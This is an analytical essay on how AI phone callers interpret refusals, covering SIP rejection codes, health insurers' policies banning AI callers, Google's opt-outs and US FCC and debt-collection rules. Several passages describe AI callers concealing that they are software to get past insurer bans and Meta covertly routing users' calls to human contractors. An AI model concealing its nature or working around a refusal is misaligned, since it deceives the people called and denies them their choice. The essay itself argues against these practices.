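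Even the specification doesn't fully separate refusals by people from refusals by machines. Schulzrinne lets a phone send a 607 either because its owner asked or because of "some UA-internal logic" (the UA, or user agent, is the phone's SIP software), so a screening app on the roofer's phone could send one without him. Reports from people can also be misleading. Schulzrinne mentions recipients who flag a business out of revenge or by accident, scammers who fake an innocent party's number, and numbers that pass to new subscribers with their old reputation attached. He therefore wants the people whom a block list protects to be able to see and undo it, and he advises against network-wide blocking based on 607s unless the caller's identity has been authenticated.

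The caller should treat a person's mistake differently from a filter's. If the roofer mistakes the assistant for a telemarketer and presses "unwanted", he has still refused, though on bad information. If a filter makes the same mistake, he may never learn that the assistant called.

### The pharmacy's email

Burger and Nagda discuss a pharmacy that phones a customer to say that her prescription is ready. She doesn't recognise the call and mistakenly marks it as unwanted, so the pharmacy receives a 607. Burger and Nagda say that a legitimate caller should take this as a reason to stop calling. But the pharmacy has a relationship with her, so it can email her, or leave a note for the pharmacist to ask her not to reject its calls in future.

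This is a channel switch after a caller-level refusal. Most people would welcome it, but it would be dangerous as a general rule. Burger and Nagda allow a legitimate caller to try other channels if the caller "believes" the refusal was an error, and sales teams are inclined to believe that.

The example is acceptable because the customer had asked for the prescription and presumably wants to collect it, which gives the pharmacy reason to think that she made a mistake. If the pharmacy had called to sell vitamins, it would have the same customer and the same email address, but only its own hope of a sale and no evidence from her earlier conduct.

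If the pharmacy had bought her email address from a data broker, it would be contacting her through a channel she never gave it. If it kept calling while waiting for a reply to the email, it would be overriding her refusal, whereas the pharmacy in the original example only asks her to reconsider. One email is enough to ask. A customer who ignores it or says no has now refused with full information, and the pharmacy should leave the prescription on the shelf.

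Burger and Nagda name only the relationship, but the other conditions seem to make the relationship count. The stakes matter too, because a missed prescription could harm the customer, whereas a missed quote mostly hurts the caller.

The homeowner's assistant does badly on this test if the roofer answers its first call with a 607. The roofer never asked to hear from it and has no dealings with the homeowner. He may well have mistaken it for a telemarketer, as people do with unknown numbers, but he may also have had five such calls that week and be tired of them. His website gives an email address for enquiries, which would normally be an invitation to write, but he has just rejected this caller in particular. The assistant should report back to the homeowner, who can still ring him herself.

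It would be different if he were halfway through the work on her roof and the assistant were calling to say that water was coming in. She would then be his customer and he would have good reason to want the message, so a short email explaining who called would be fair.

### Appeals that go to the filter's operator

With a 608, the caller appeals to whoever runs the filter. Burger and Nagda considered giving the caller another way to reach the person instead, but decided against it because most of the calls that intermediaries block will be illegal. If the code included the roofer's email address with each rejection, it would give illegal callers another way to reach him.

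The contact card therefore describes the operator. It must give at least one web address, email address, phone number or postal address. In one of the standard's examples, the name on the card is "Robocall Adjudication". If the caller's equipment is too old to read the card, a newer machine along the route should pass on the details, for instance in a recorded announcement that the call "has been rejected by" the operator, with a number to call. The standard does not cover what the operator does with an appeal.

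The operator signs the contact card cryptographically to guard against two attacks. Somebody could send thousands of callers forged 608s with a victim's address on them, so that the victim receives all the complaints. Or the card could direct callers to a fake appeals desk that asks for personal information. Each card also has a time stamp, and Burger and Nagda suggest that callers' software reject cards more than about a minute old.

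If operators tell callers that a filter has stopped them, spammers learn it too and can change their behaviour. The standard lets an operator leave out the card if there are signs that the caller would misuse it, and suggests that operators might send it only to callers whose number has passed authentication.

Besides appealing, a caller blocked by a filter can try another channel. If a filter had stopped the pharmacy's call, the customer herself would not have refused anything, so the pharmacy could email her. The filter's operator has authority over the roofer's calls but not his inbox, so after a 608 the assistant can likewise send one email to his published address, but it shouldn't call him from a different number.

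### The American rule since March 2026

In the United States, a modified 603 prevailed over the 608. The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, required transparency and effective redress for callers whose calls were wrongly blocked. The FCC responded by requiring phone companies that block calls to return a 607 or 608 (FCC, 2021). According to *SIP 603+ blocking notification standard approved*, an overview from the telecoms software company TransNexus, the phone companies' trade association objected in May 2021 that the standards weren't finished and that its members couldn't meet the January 2022 deadline. The FCC then temporarily let them use a plain 603, and in August 2022 the standards body ATIS published a new version, called 603+.

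The FCC's 2025 order made 603+ the only code companies may use when they block a call based on "reasonable analytics", meaning software that judges whether a call is likely to be unwanted or illegal. Since the rule took effect on March 25, 2026 (*Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls*, Federal Register, 2025), companies may no longer use 607, 608 or a plain 603 for such blocks.

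A 603+ response has the same number as an ordinary decline but says "Network Blocked" instead of "Decline". It must also include a web address, phone number or email address for appeals. TransNexus explains that it also gives the part of the network where the block occurred, which helps show how far the refusal reaches. If the block occurred in the network that serves the roofer, his phone company blocked the call on his behalf. If it occurred in the network where the call began, the assistant's own phone company blocked it, and neither the roofer nor anyone acting for him has refused anything.

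The FCC preferred 603+ to 608 mainly because of the contact card. It found that few phone companies sent 608s, and that those that did left out the card. Callers therefore learned that software had blocked them, but not whose software it was or how to complain. Some commenters thought that adding the card would take years. The FCC's order describes the card as optional, although Burger and Nagda's standard requires it unless the caller seems likely to misuse it.

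With 603+, software that looks only at the number will read a filter's block as a person's decline, the confusion that Burger and Nagda wanted to prevent. The FCC acknowledges that callers may have to update their equipment to read the words as well, but doesn't think this will be hard. The problem is harder to fix on older, non-internet networks, which have a single code, 21, for both cases. A company that receives a 21 and can't tell which was meant may pass it on as a plain 603.

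The rule also leaves out several kinds of block. A phone company need not notify the caller if it blocks a number at the customer's request without using analytics, or because the number is on a list of those that should never make calls. It also need not send a 607 when a person rejects a caller. The FCC considered requiring that and declined, because earlier comments had raised privacy concerns that it thought outweighed the benefit to callers. It doesn't describe those concerns, but one might be that somebody who blocks an abusive former partner may not want the network to confirm it.

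American callers therefore get the fullest explanation when software refuses their call, while a person's refusal may come with none. This is awkward for an AI caller, which most needs to obey the person's refusal. But phone companies must now label their analytics-based blocks, so a plain 603 is better evidence than before that a person declined, at least if the call stayed on internet networks. The AI caller can then treat it like any other unexplained decline.

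Appealing against a 603+ should be quicker than appealing against a block used to be. One calling company told the FCC that it spent 10 to 20 hours diagnosing a single mistaken block before it could open a complaint with the right phone company. The contact details in a 603+ remove most of that work, and the FCC's rules require a status update within 24 hours. But the appeal process is designed for organisations. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests*, guidance from the phone companies' trade association, lets phone companies ask for the name of the calling business, a contact person, the affected numbers, an assertion that the caller has the right to use them, the times of the calls and a statement of why the block was inappropriate.

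A homeowner who wants a quote by Saturday can do little with that, and she may not even know which number her assistant called from. The company that runs the assistant can appeal, and it should, because one successful appeal may unblock the number for all the company's users. But it shouldn't automatically appeal every block, because phone companies already worry about the load. TransNexus' *SIP 603+ blocking notification*, a page for phone companies, lists protection from "a flood of invalid redress requests" among the things to plan for.

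### Refusals after the call connects

None of these codes normally accompanies an AI receptionist's "We can't help with that", because the call has already connected.

Makers of screeners could partly solve this with SIP. The message that ends a call can include a reason, and Schulzrinne allows 607 to be used there. A receptionist could hang up with a 607 if its owner wants no more calls from this number, and without one if the firm just doesn't repair that kind of roof. The assistant would then know whether it could call back about something else. Schulzrinne suggests that phone companies might treat a 607 sent during a call differently from one sent before it, since by then the person has heard what the caller wants. The same reasoning would apply to a receptionist that has listened to the request and understood it.

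## Health insurers that refuse calls from AI systems

Some American health insurers have published policies on AI callers, so the assistant has to guess much less about whom or what they are refusing than it does when a roofing firm's receptionist hangs up. In these cases the user is a doctor's office, and the AI caller usually belongs to a company that the office has hired.

### Why offices use AI callers and insurers object

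Before an appointment, a doctor's office needs to know whether the patient's insurance is active and what it covers. Some treatments also need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorisation, and afterwards the office may have to chase payment of the claim. Elion's *Payer-Facing AI Phone Calls*, an overview of AI products that phone insurers, lists all these tasks, along with appeals against denied claims.

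The main attraction of AI callers is that staff don't have to wait on hold. Infinitus, which sells them to the health-care industry, tells customers they can "skip the hold line". Its rival SuperDial announced in November 2026 that it had completed ten million calls to insurers. SuperDial says its successful requests average about four minutes per attempt with an insurer's automated system and 17 minutes or more with a human representative. At 17 minutes each, 30 calls would take an employee eight and a half hours.

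Long calls from AI systems take up the time of insurers' employees. Infinitus concedes that badly built AI callers can prolong calls, and that dozens calling at once clog the lines for everyone else. It competes with those callers, so it has reason to criticize them, but insurers have similar complaints. In April 2026, Cigna Healthcare's *Update to our interactive voice response (IVR) phone system* (2026) told offices that "unapproved bot calls" were reaching its staff without proper authentication. Cigna wanted to cut waiting times and protect patients' information.

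An employee who tells the wrong caller about a patient's coverage has disclosed private medical information, and a caller's voice is poor proof of identity. Fraud adds to the risk, and Kurt Spear, who investigates it for the insurer Highmark, told RecentlyHeard that the industry was starting to see criminals use AI against it. But in the same article, the Pennsylvania health system UPMC said it had not seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts.

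Insurers accept some uses of AI on the phone. Medical Mutual has an AI agent that answers offices' questions about benefits, eligibility and claims, and according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health plan customer service reps have AI in their ear*, a UnitedHealth chatbot was the first to respond to more than 65 million customer calls in 2024. An insurer can consistently use AI to answer the phone and still refuse AI callers, because answering with AI saves its employees' time while taking calls from AI uses it up. But if software answers the call, the objection about employees' time is much weaker, and only the privacy concern remains.

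### What Fidelis Care refuses

On July 3, 2024, the New York insurer Fidelis Care told doctors' offices that it could not accept calls from "Artificial Intelligence (AI) entities or other automated systems" (Fidelis Care, 2024). The policy covers questions about claims, payment records and "any other inquiries". Fidelis says its representatives may speak only with a live person, to verify health information and comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It encourages offices to use its web portal. Fidelis reposted the policy on July 1, 2026, changing only the job title of the person to contact with questions (Fidelis Care, 2026).

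When a health insurer refuses calls from AI systems, the refusal applies to every AI caller and every question, with no end date, but only to phone calls. An AI caller that redials or asks about something else disregards the refusal, as does an office that switches to another AI vendor to make its calls.

Fidelis's refusal seems to apply even to a vendor whose AI caller is much better than the clumsy ones of 2024. Fidelis renewed the policy two years later, and its stated reason depends on whether the caller is a person, not on how well it speaks.

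The refusal doesn't extend to the office itself, so someone from the office can call a minute later with the same question. It is harder to classify a call in which software waits on hold and a person takes over when a Fidelis employee answers. Google has offered a feature like this since 2024, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Fidelis's ban on calls from automated systems seems to cover such a call, but the reason for the ban does not, because the Fidelis employee speaks only to a person. The reason seems the better guide here, as long as the person is ready to speak as soon as the employee picks up.

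It is harder to say whether the office's AI agent may use the portal. The question matters in practice because SuperDial's agents already collect answers from insurers' portals. Fidelis refuses AI calls because of what its employees may do when they talk to callers. An office that logs in to a portal identifies itself without talking to anyone, so the refusal doesn't extend to the portal.

But an agent doesn't have permission to use the portal just because Fidelis hasn't refused it there. Unlike a roofer's advertised phone number, patient records behind a login are off limits unless the insurer says otherwise. Fidelis has invited "providers" to use the portal, but it may have meant only their staff. The office can check the terms that came with its login. If they don't mention software, the office should ask its Fidelis contact before letting an agent log in as though it were an employee.

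### Insurers that set conditions

Fidelis presents its refusal as a matter of privacy law, but Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas has a different policy under the same federal law. In its notice *Information regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) calls*, the insurer says offices should name their AI vendors and supply a copy of the business associate agreement with each, the contract in which a vendor agrees to protect patients' information. The insurer uses these details to validate callers.

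If the Kansas insurer is right about the law, HIPAA does not require Fidelis to refuse every AI caller, but Fidelis may still refuse more than the law requires. An office that finds Fidelis's reason unconvincing can raise it with its Fidelis contact, but its AI caller should not call Fidelis in the meantime.

The Kansas notice doesn't explain what happens when an unregistered vendor calls. If an employee turns the vendor away because she can't validate it, the sensible reading is that the refusal lasts until the office files the registration paperwork. It would be fair to call again after that, but not to redial sooner in the hope of reaching a less careful employee.

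In a version of the notice for professional providers, BCBSKS reports an influx of AI calls to check patients' eligibility and warns that these calls will count against an incentive for offices that use electronic self-service. An office can still have an AI system call, but the incentive gives it a reason to try the website first.

Cigna's phone system requires callers to enter a tax identification number, select a reason for the call, or enter a patient's member number. Since the April change, it disconnects any caller, human or AI, who does none of these. An AI caller that gets cut off can fairly call back with the right number. Choosing "claims" from a menu is enough to pass, so the test mainly stops bots that can't handle a phone menu. But passing doesn't mean Cigna has approved the bot. Cigna's word "unapproved" implies that it accepts some AI callers and not others, so a vendor that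 has never spoken to Cigna should ask before it starts calling.

### Molina's ban

Molina Healthcare's *Immediate Compliance Required* (2026), a May 11 bulletin to doctors and hospitals in its Californian network, forbids them to use AI-generated voices in calls to Molina. The ban covers billing, eligibility, prior authorisation and "any other administrative or operational function". It applies whether the doctor or hospital runs the AI system or a third party does. Central Health Medicare Plan sent its own *Immediate Compliance Required* (2026) to its network on the same day.

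Fidelis says it won't take calls from AI systems, while Molina tells offices not to make them. Molina bases the ban on its provider manual, which is part of each office's contract, and threatens "contractual and regulatory consequences". Offices must also put controls in place to stop AI calls from happening again. An office breaks its contract when its AI system dials Molina, so it can't treat the rule as waived even if a Molina employee answers the system's questions.

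Molina gives no reason for the voice ban and doesn't mention its web portal. It defines AI broadly enough to include much ordinary software, but the calling ban covers only synthetic voices. AI software that drafts questions for a human caller or takes notes on the answers therefore seems to be allowed. Taken literally, the ban also covers an employee who can't speak and uses a text-to-speech device, though Molina almost certainly didn't intend this. A separate part of the bulletin forbids offices to let AI deny, delay or reduce care without review by a clinician. That part also mentions prior authorisation, but it concerns medical decisions, not who may phone.

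Fidelis and Molina addressed their policies to doctors' offices, so neither policy clearly covers a call that a patient's own AI assistant makes about a bill.

### Refusals that apply to people too

Some insurers have responded to the same pressure on their phone lines without mentioning AI. Blue Cross NC's *Provider Benefit and Eligibility Phone Line Closing September 1, 2026* (2026) ended phone inquiries about benefits and eligibility for everyone and directed offices to its portal and chat service. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island's *Call Center Updates* (2026) covers offices and third parties that ask for the same information more than once. An employee now tells them the insurer has already answered and gives them the earlier call's reference number. An AI caller that keeps no memory between calls could easily ask for the same information again, and the reference number helps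 only if the office kept the first answer.

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, has the most developed procedure. CMS's *Updates to Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6 Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2026) tells the companies that handle Medicare claims to look for callers who refuse to use self-service, keep asking similar questions or are disrespectful to staff. Calls from these callers' numbers then go to a recorded message with an email address, and they must write to that address before any more calls can connect.

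This refusal applies to the caller and offers a way to seek redress. A caller who switches to email is following the message's instructions. But blocking a vendor's number could also shut out the vendor's other clients. *Medicare Provider Alert*, from Palmetto GBA, one of these claims companies, describes another remedy. If a vendor keeps tying up the phone lines, Palmetto may contact the office that hired it, on the grounds that the vendor represents the practice.

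| Insurer | What it refuses | A fair next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelis Care | All AI callers, by phone | Have a person call, or have staff use the portal |
| Molina Healthcare | AI voices in calls from its network | Have a person call |
| BCBSKS | No stated refusal, but it wants to validate callers | Register the vendor, then call |
| Cigna Healthcare | Any caller who gives none of three details | Call back with the details, if Cigna approves the vendor |
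| Blue Cross NC | Phone questions on benefits and eligibility, from anyone | Use the portal or chat |
| BCBSRI | A question it has already answered | Look up the earlier answer |
| CMS | Numbers of callers who misuse the line | Email the address in the recorded message |

### What the calling companies say

Infinitus and SuperDial both say insurers still take their calls. But both want to reassure customers who have heard about the refusals, so their accounts deserve less weight. SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?* also makes nearly the same points as the Infinitus post, in nearly the same order, so it adds little independent confirmation.

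Both companies say they call from stable phone numbers, tell insurers how many calls to expect, and look for an answer in digital sources before phoning. Infinitus adds that most of the larger insurers have dedicated lines or call centres for its AI agents, some with specially trained staff, but it acknowledges a few exceptions. Fidelis and Molina are presumably among them, since neither exempts well-behaved vendors from its refusal.

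Even so, the practices they describe are good ones. If a vendor always calls from the same number, an insurer can block that vendor and still accept others, so it has less need to refuse all AI callers. The vendor also has more to lose, because blocking that one number would block its calls for all its customers. Rotating numbers, which some sales software offers, would remove both advantages.

A dedicated line is better still, because the insurer has explicitly agreed to take AI calls on it. The vendor shouldn't assume that this agreement also lets its AI agents call the general number when the dedicated line is busy.

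SuperDial now wants to be judged by resolved requests rather than completed calls. Its agents use whichever channel can supply the answer: an electronic transaction, a portal, a fax service or a phone call. This helps insurers that want fewer calls, but the software may treat every refusal as a reason to try another channel. That is appropriate when Blue Cross NC sends callers to its portal, but would be wrong if an insurer had refused to give SuperDial the information at all.

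### AI callers that don't say what they are

An insurer can enforce a refusal of all AI callers only if it can recognise them. Suppose an AI system with a convincing voice calls Fidelis, gives the name of a doctor's office and never mentions that it is software. It may well get its answer, even though Fidelis's refusal already covers the call. Hiding that it is an AI system is worse than openly redialling, because an employee who knows she is talking to one can refuse again.

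If the insurer has no policy on AI callers, a caller that doesn't disclose that it is an AI isn't disregarding a refusal, but it is preventing the insurer from making one. It is better for the AI to identify itself at the start of the call. Lilly (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* that Gemini does this, introducing itself as an AI assistant speaking for the user.

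An AI assistant can lose calls by disclosing that it is an AI. *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse's phone calls?*, a Financial Express article relaying a Reuters report, quotes a Meta employee who had the company's AI assistant, Muse, call his insurance company: "They keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." To deal with such rejections, Meta gave half of its employees a version that could pass calls to human contractors. A Meta vice president wrote that some tests with human callers had reached success rates of 95% to 98%, above the rate for AI calls.

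Having a person make the call is fair to a business that refuses AI callers, because the business asked for a human caller. Meta's mistake was in how it treated its users. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI* says that some testers reportedly didn't know beforehand that a person would make their call. People might tell an AI system things about their health or money that they wouldn't want a contractor to hear. Meta withdrew the feature after employees objected. When a business refuses AI callers, an assistant can offer to have a person call, but it should ask the user first.

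Some insurers try to detect AI callers rather than rely on them to identify themselves. Pindrop sells software that runs in the background of a call and checks the caller's speech, cadence and behaviour, along with phone network and device data, for signs of a synthetic voice. A Pindrop vice president told RecentlyHeard that some customers had seen 15,000 bot calls in a couple of months. He also said that synthetic voices had become much more realistic in two years, although some still change accent or start to imitate the employee mid-call. As with spam filtering, when few calls are synthetic, even an accurate detector can flag many real people, so an insurer should let flagged callers prove who they are before hanging up.

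Disclosure laws give insurers limited help in identifying AI callers. California's 2018 bot law, as passed, covered online accounts that mislead people to sell them something or influence their vote, so it left out phone calls about claims. The European Union's broader AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. An American insurer may get more help from a contract like Molina's, which explicitly bans cloned voices.

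### Opting out of Google's calls

A small business can't write a ban on AI calls into its callers' contracts, but it can opt out of Google's automated calls. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reported in July 2025 that each call begins with an announcement that an automated system from Google is calling on a user's behalf.

A business owner can specify which automated calls to refuse more precisely in the settings of the firm's Business Profile, its listing on Google, than by asking a caller to stop. According to Google, the settings have separate switches for calls about customers' bookings and inquiries and for calls to keep the profile up to date. A roofer could therefore refuse automated requests for quotes and still let Google call to check his opening hours.

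The request "Please remove my business from your list" makes no such distinction. Google gives the same phrase on its page about calls that confirm business information, which suggests that one spoken refusal covers both kinds of call. It apparently doesn't cover calls that map a firm's phone menu. To stop those, the owner has to call a separate number and leave a voicemail, which few people would guess after telling Google to stop calling.

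New products have made it less clear how far the opt-out reaches. In November 2026, Google began letting people ask the AI chat in Google Maps to phone businesses. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* notes that Google hasn't said whether these calls follow the existing setting. Finance.ua's *Google расширяет Gemini для звонков в магазины и рестораны*, relaying a CNET report, says that businesses can opt out of Gemini's calls too, but that it isn't clear whether all of them can. Google should apply the old refusals to both products, because an owner who said "stop calling my business" was talking to Google and probably neither knew nor cared which product was used.

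The opt-out doesn't stop calls from other companies. A roofer who has switched off Google's calls can still get calls from Muse, and Meta has no way to know that he refused Google. Even if it knew, it shouldn't infer that he refuses all AI callers, since he may just have had too many calls from Google. If he wants to refuse them all, he can say so publicly, as Fidelis did, on his website or in his recorded greeting. That would cover future AI callers too, but only if each one checks the website or listens to the greeting.

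## American rules on "stop": the FCC and the debt collection regulation

When a business owner tells Google to stop calling, Google decides how much that refusal covers. American regulators have written rules on this for two kinds of caller. The FCC's rules cover businesses' automated calls and texts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation F covers debt collectors. Under the FCC's rules, the scope of a refusal now depends mainly on subject, while under Regulation F it depends mainly on medium, so the same "stop" can have quite different effects.

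Many calls like an AI assistant's request to a roofer for a quote fall outside both sets of rules, and neither regulator had such calls in mind. The FCC's rules may still apply to some. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), callers need prior consent for certain automated calls, and the regulation that implements it, published online as eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, binds any "person or entity" that uses an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft published three weeks before the agency adopted its newest rules, lists home lines, mobile phones and a few others as the protected numbers. An assistant with a synthetic voice may therefore need the roofer's consent to call his mobile, though not an ordinary office landline. If he advertises the mobile number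 for enquiries, he has arguably consented.

The FCC ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial one. A company therefore needs the same consent to have an AI agent phone its customers as it does to play them a recording. Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that AI-generated marketing calls, and some informational calls that don't need consent, must include an automated way to opt out during the call.

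Regulation F applies to the debt collector whether an employee, a recording or an AI system makes the call, and it has no separate category for AI voices. It mostly covers firms that collect debts owed to somebody else, so it usually doesn't apply to a bank collecting from its own customers. A collector that uses an AI voice has to follow both Regulation F and the FCC's rules.

### From "revoke all" to a single category

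The FCC uses "robocall" to mean a call in an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a call or text from an autodialer. At its broadest, a consumer's "stop" withdraws consent to robocalls from one company. An employee of that company may still dial the number by hand to discuss an overdue bill, because this rule never required consent for such a call.

The FCC (2025) explained that under the 2024 rule, once a person had withdrawn consent by any reasonable method, the caller had to treat it as "definitively revoked" and send no more robocalls or robotexts unless an exemption applied. Lawyers called this "revoke all". If a customer replied "stop" to an electricity company's payment reminder, the company would also have had to stop its automated notices about power cuts, by voice as well as by text.

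The rule was due to apply from April 11, 2025, but four days earlier the FCC postponed this part of it by a year, after several associations of banks and other financial institutions asked for more time. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) postponed it again, to January 31, 2027. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), the agency wanted to finish reviewing the rule before companies spent money complying with it.

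The FCC ended its review with order FCC 26-67, adopted on September 30, 2026, and in force since November 25. A company may now treat a "stop" sent in reply to an informational message as applying "only to the specific category of informational robocalls and text messages" that prompted it, according to the rule as quoted in Legal 500's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules For Informational Calls, Seeks Comment On Further Changes* (2026). The electricity company can drop the payment reminders and keep sending notices about power cuts. It may also continue to apply every "stop" to everything.

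The FCC's main reason in the draft is that "revoke all" would have stopped messages that people still wanted. A consumer annoyed by payment reminders might not realise that replying "stop" would also end fraud alerts, login codes and appointment reminders. Electricity companies also worried that a customer's "stop" could have seemed to forbid notices that the law requires them to send.

Fraud alerts are the most striking example, but login codes and notices of power cuts are clearer ones, because banks may send certain fraud alerts without any consent, up to three messages per event over three days. The 2024 rule did not change exemptions like this.

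The American Bankers Association also cited a survey in which 62% of respondents were concerned that the rule would make their bank stop all messages, including fraud alerts. The survey adds little, because the association wanted the rule changed and few people would say they were happy to lose fraud alerts. The National Consumer Law Center's support for the change is more persuasive, because the Center represents the other side in these disputes. According to the draft, no commenter opposed the change.

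The consumer lawyers wanted the narrower reading to apply only if the company clearly stated in the message that "stop" would end just that type of message, and also offered an automated way to end all of them. The FCC adopted the narrower reading but left the second requirement for later, asking the public whether companies should have to offer a one-step way to stop everything. For now, a customer who wants no more messages from her electricity company may have to say "stop" several times, which the FCC accepts as a minimal burden.

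How much a refusal stops depends on how finely companies divide their messages. National Law Review's *FCC Narrows the TCPA “Revoke All” Rule, Permits Exclusive Opt-Out Methods* (2026) notes that the order gives examples of categories but never defines one. Kelley Drye reads it as letting companies apply opt-outs "at a campaign level". A company could try to treat "payment due next week", "payment due tomorrow" and "payment overdue" as three campaigns and make the customer refuse each. That would be hard to reconcile with the FCC's reason for the change, which was to follow what consumers want, because someone who stops one reminder about a bill presumably wants no more reminders about that bill.

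Marketing is not divided this way. A person who replies "stop" to one advertisement ends all robocalls and robotexts that contain marketing from that company, and the FCC reminded telemarketers that a do-not-call request also binds affiliated firms that the consumer would reasonably expect it to cover. The justification in the draft is that marketing is a single category with no exemptions from the consent requirement. This is a weak reason, because a missing exemption doesn't make a credit card offer and a car loan offer the same thing. A better reason is that missing an advertisement does very little harm, while missing a notice about a power cut may leave someone with a freezer full of spoiled food.

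Under the FCC's rules, the caller may read a refusal narrowly when the refused message is likely to be useful, but must read it broadly when the message mainly serves the caller. Refusing either marketing or informational messages does not stop the other kind.

### One text to ask what "stop" meant

Under the 2024 rule, a company that sent a person several kinds of text could answer her "stop" with a single confirmation text, and could use it to ask whether she meant all of them. If she didn't reply, the company had to stop every text that needed consent.

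The FCC appears to have dropped that provision. In its draft, the amended paragraph protects a text that "merely confirms the text recipient's revocation request" and contains no marketing. It no longer includes the permission to ask a question or the rule on silence. National Law Review reports that, alongside the adopted order, the FCC sought public comment on a proposal to let companies ask people which category they meant to stop. Replies to the first round of comments are due by December 28, 2026. Until the FCC decides, a company that sends a clarifying question can't rely on this paragraph for protection.

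A company may still send a plain confirmation. If it does so within five minutes, the FCC presumes that the person's earlier consent covers the message. A company that takes longer has to show that the delay was reasonable.

Under the 2024 version, a person who ignored the company's question about the scope of their refusal had refused everything. Now a person who sends "stop" to an informational text and gets no reply has refused only one category of message, unless the company chooses to apply the refusal more broadly.

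Some of the parties want a version of the old default back. In June 2026 the American Bankers Association, the National Consumer Law Center and ACA International, which represents debt collectors, sent the FCC a joint letter proposing further changes. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FCC Updates TCPA Consent Revocation Rules, Seeks Comment On Further Changes* (2026) explains that the FCC has asked whether treating a customer's failure to answer a clarifying message as a refusal of everything might go against what the customer intended, a concern the electricity companies' trade association had raised.

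The concern is fair, because people ignore texts for many reasons. Someone who types "stop" and puts her phone away may never see the question, and would be surprised to lose her login codes. But the default also affects how the company behaves. The company has good reason to ask clearly and promptly if silence stops all of its texts, but does better by never asking if silence stops only one category.

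For a caller that has no rule to follow, the 2024 arrangement is a good model. It allowed one clarifying question, sent at once through the channel the person had just used, with no marketing. Someone who has just written "stop" can answer that with one word, but the same question a week later would feel like another attempt. A company that gets no answer should lean towards reading "stop" broadly, at least for messages the person can do without, because she has already shown that she is losing patience.

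### Refusals that a caller may ignore

The other half of FCC 26-67 concerns how a person refuses. In 2015 the FCC decided that consumers could withdraw consent in any reasonable way that clearly expressed a wish for no more calls. According to DLA Piper's *FCC TCPA Rule Lets Businesses Designate An Exclusive Opt-out Method* (2026), the FCC reasoned at the time that letting companies require their own method would "materially impair" the right to refuse. The 2024 rule expressly barred companies from naming an exclusive method (Federal Register, 2024).

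Companies may now name one. They can choose any or all of the following:

- an automated voice or key-press option during the call
- a reply text with one of seven words: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe"
- a website or phone number that the company provides for opting out

A company that does this must disclose the method clearly on the call or in the text. It then does not have to process a refusal that arrives in any other way. A text can mention just one of the seven words, as in "Reply STOP to opt out", but the company must accept all seven.

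If a company has properly designated reply texts with the standard words as the only way to opt out, and a customer replies "please leave me alone", the law lets the company keep texting her even though her refusal is clear.

The FCC had practical reasons for this. In the draft, it agrees with companies that the old standard forced them to process unusual refusals by hand, which was slow and expensive, and to argue case by case about what counted as reasonable. One commenter accused litigants of avoiding simple opt-out instructions and using ambiguous phrases that software would miss, in order to sue. Damages are $500 per violation, or $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing, according to NCLC's *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, a guide for consumers' lawyers. The consumer lawyers still supported exclusive methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed,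 since an automated system can act on a refusal faster than a clerk.

These reasons are much weaker when the caller is a capable AI system. Simple software recognised "stop" but not "I've asked you people twice already", while an AI agent that can discuss a payment plan can understand either as a request not to call again. Suppose a bank designates a key press as its only way to opt out, and a customer says the second phrase to its AI agent during a payment reminder. The bank may be within the FCC's rules if it calls again next week, but it would be disregarding a refusal that its agent had understood. The agent should either record the refusal or, at the least, tell the customer which key to press before the call ends.

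The old standard still applies to a company that designates no method. If a customer can show that she asked it to stop in some unlisted way, the law presumes that she withdrew consent. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader notes that the company must then show that her method wasn't reasonable.

Companies have a reasonable time, up to ten business days, to act on even a correctly delivered refusal. The FCC has asked whether to cut this to seven, now that companies can insist on automated methods. It is also considering whether a refusal should cover only the phone number the person used or every number on her account. Someone with a mobile and a home line could otherwise have to opt out twice.

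These rules have two limits. The first is that a text counts as a robocall only if an autodialer sends it. In 2021 the Supreme Court defined autodialers as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, so most systems that text a list of known customers probably don't qualify. Phone companies and their trade association have separate rules for business texts, and a "stop" may work under those.

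NCLC explains that, since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. National Law Review's *How Will the FCC’s New TCPA Rules Change Call and Text Opt-Outs?* (2026) warns that nobody yet knows how judges will apply the new rules. A judge could decide that the statute itself lets people withdraw consent in plain English, whatever method a company has designated.

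### How Regulation F divides a refusal

The FCC also rejected a request from ACA International, which represents debt collectors. ACA wanted companies overseen by another regulator to be allowed to accept opt-outs only through that regulator's method, and it cited debt collection regulations that require consumers to write to a collector to stop all contact. The FCC replied that it had too little evidence of how well such methods protect consumers. A debt collector therefore can't require consumers to send a letter to stop its robocalls.

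Regulation F, the debt collection regulation, implements the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act and has applied since November 30, 2021. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary explains how to apply it. The FCC's September 2026 draft still treats requirements of this kind as ones callers may have to follow.

The debt collection regulation recognises several kinds of refusal that differ in scope. The most useful for an AI caller is the refusal of a medium. If a person asks a collector not to use a particular means of contact, such as phone calls, the collector must stop using it. She doesn't have to write, give a reason or use a special word. According to the commentary, she can also rule out one phone number or address and leave others open, and the collector may ask follow-up questions about which media she prefers.

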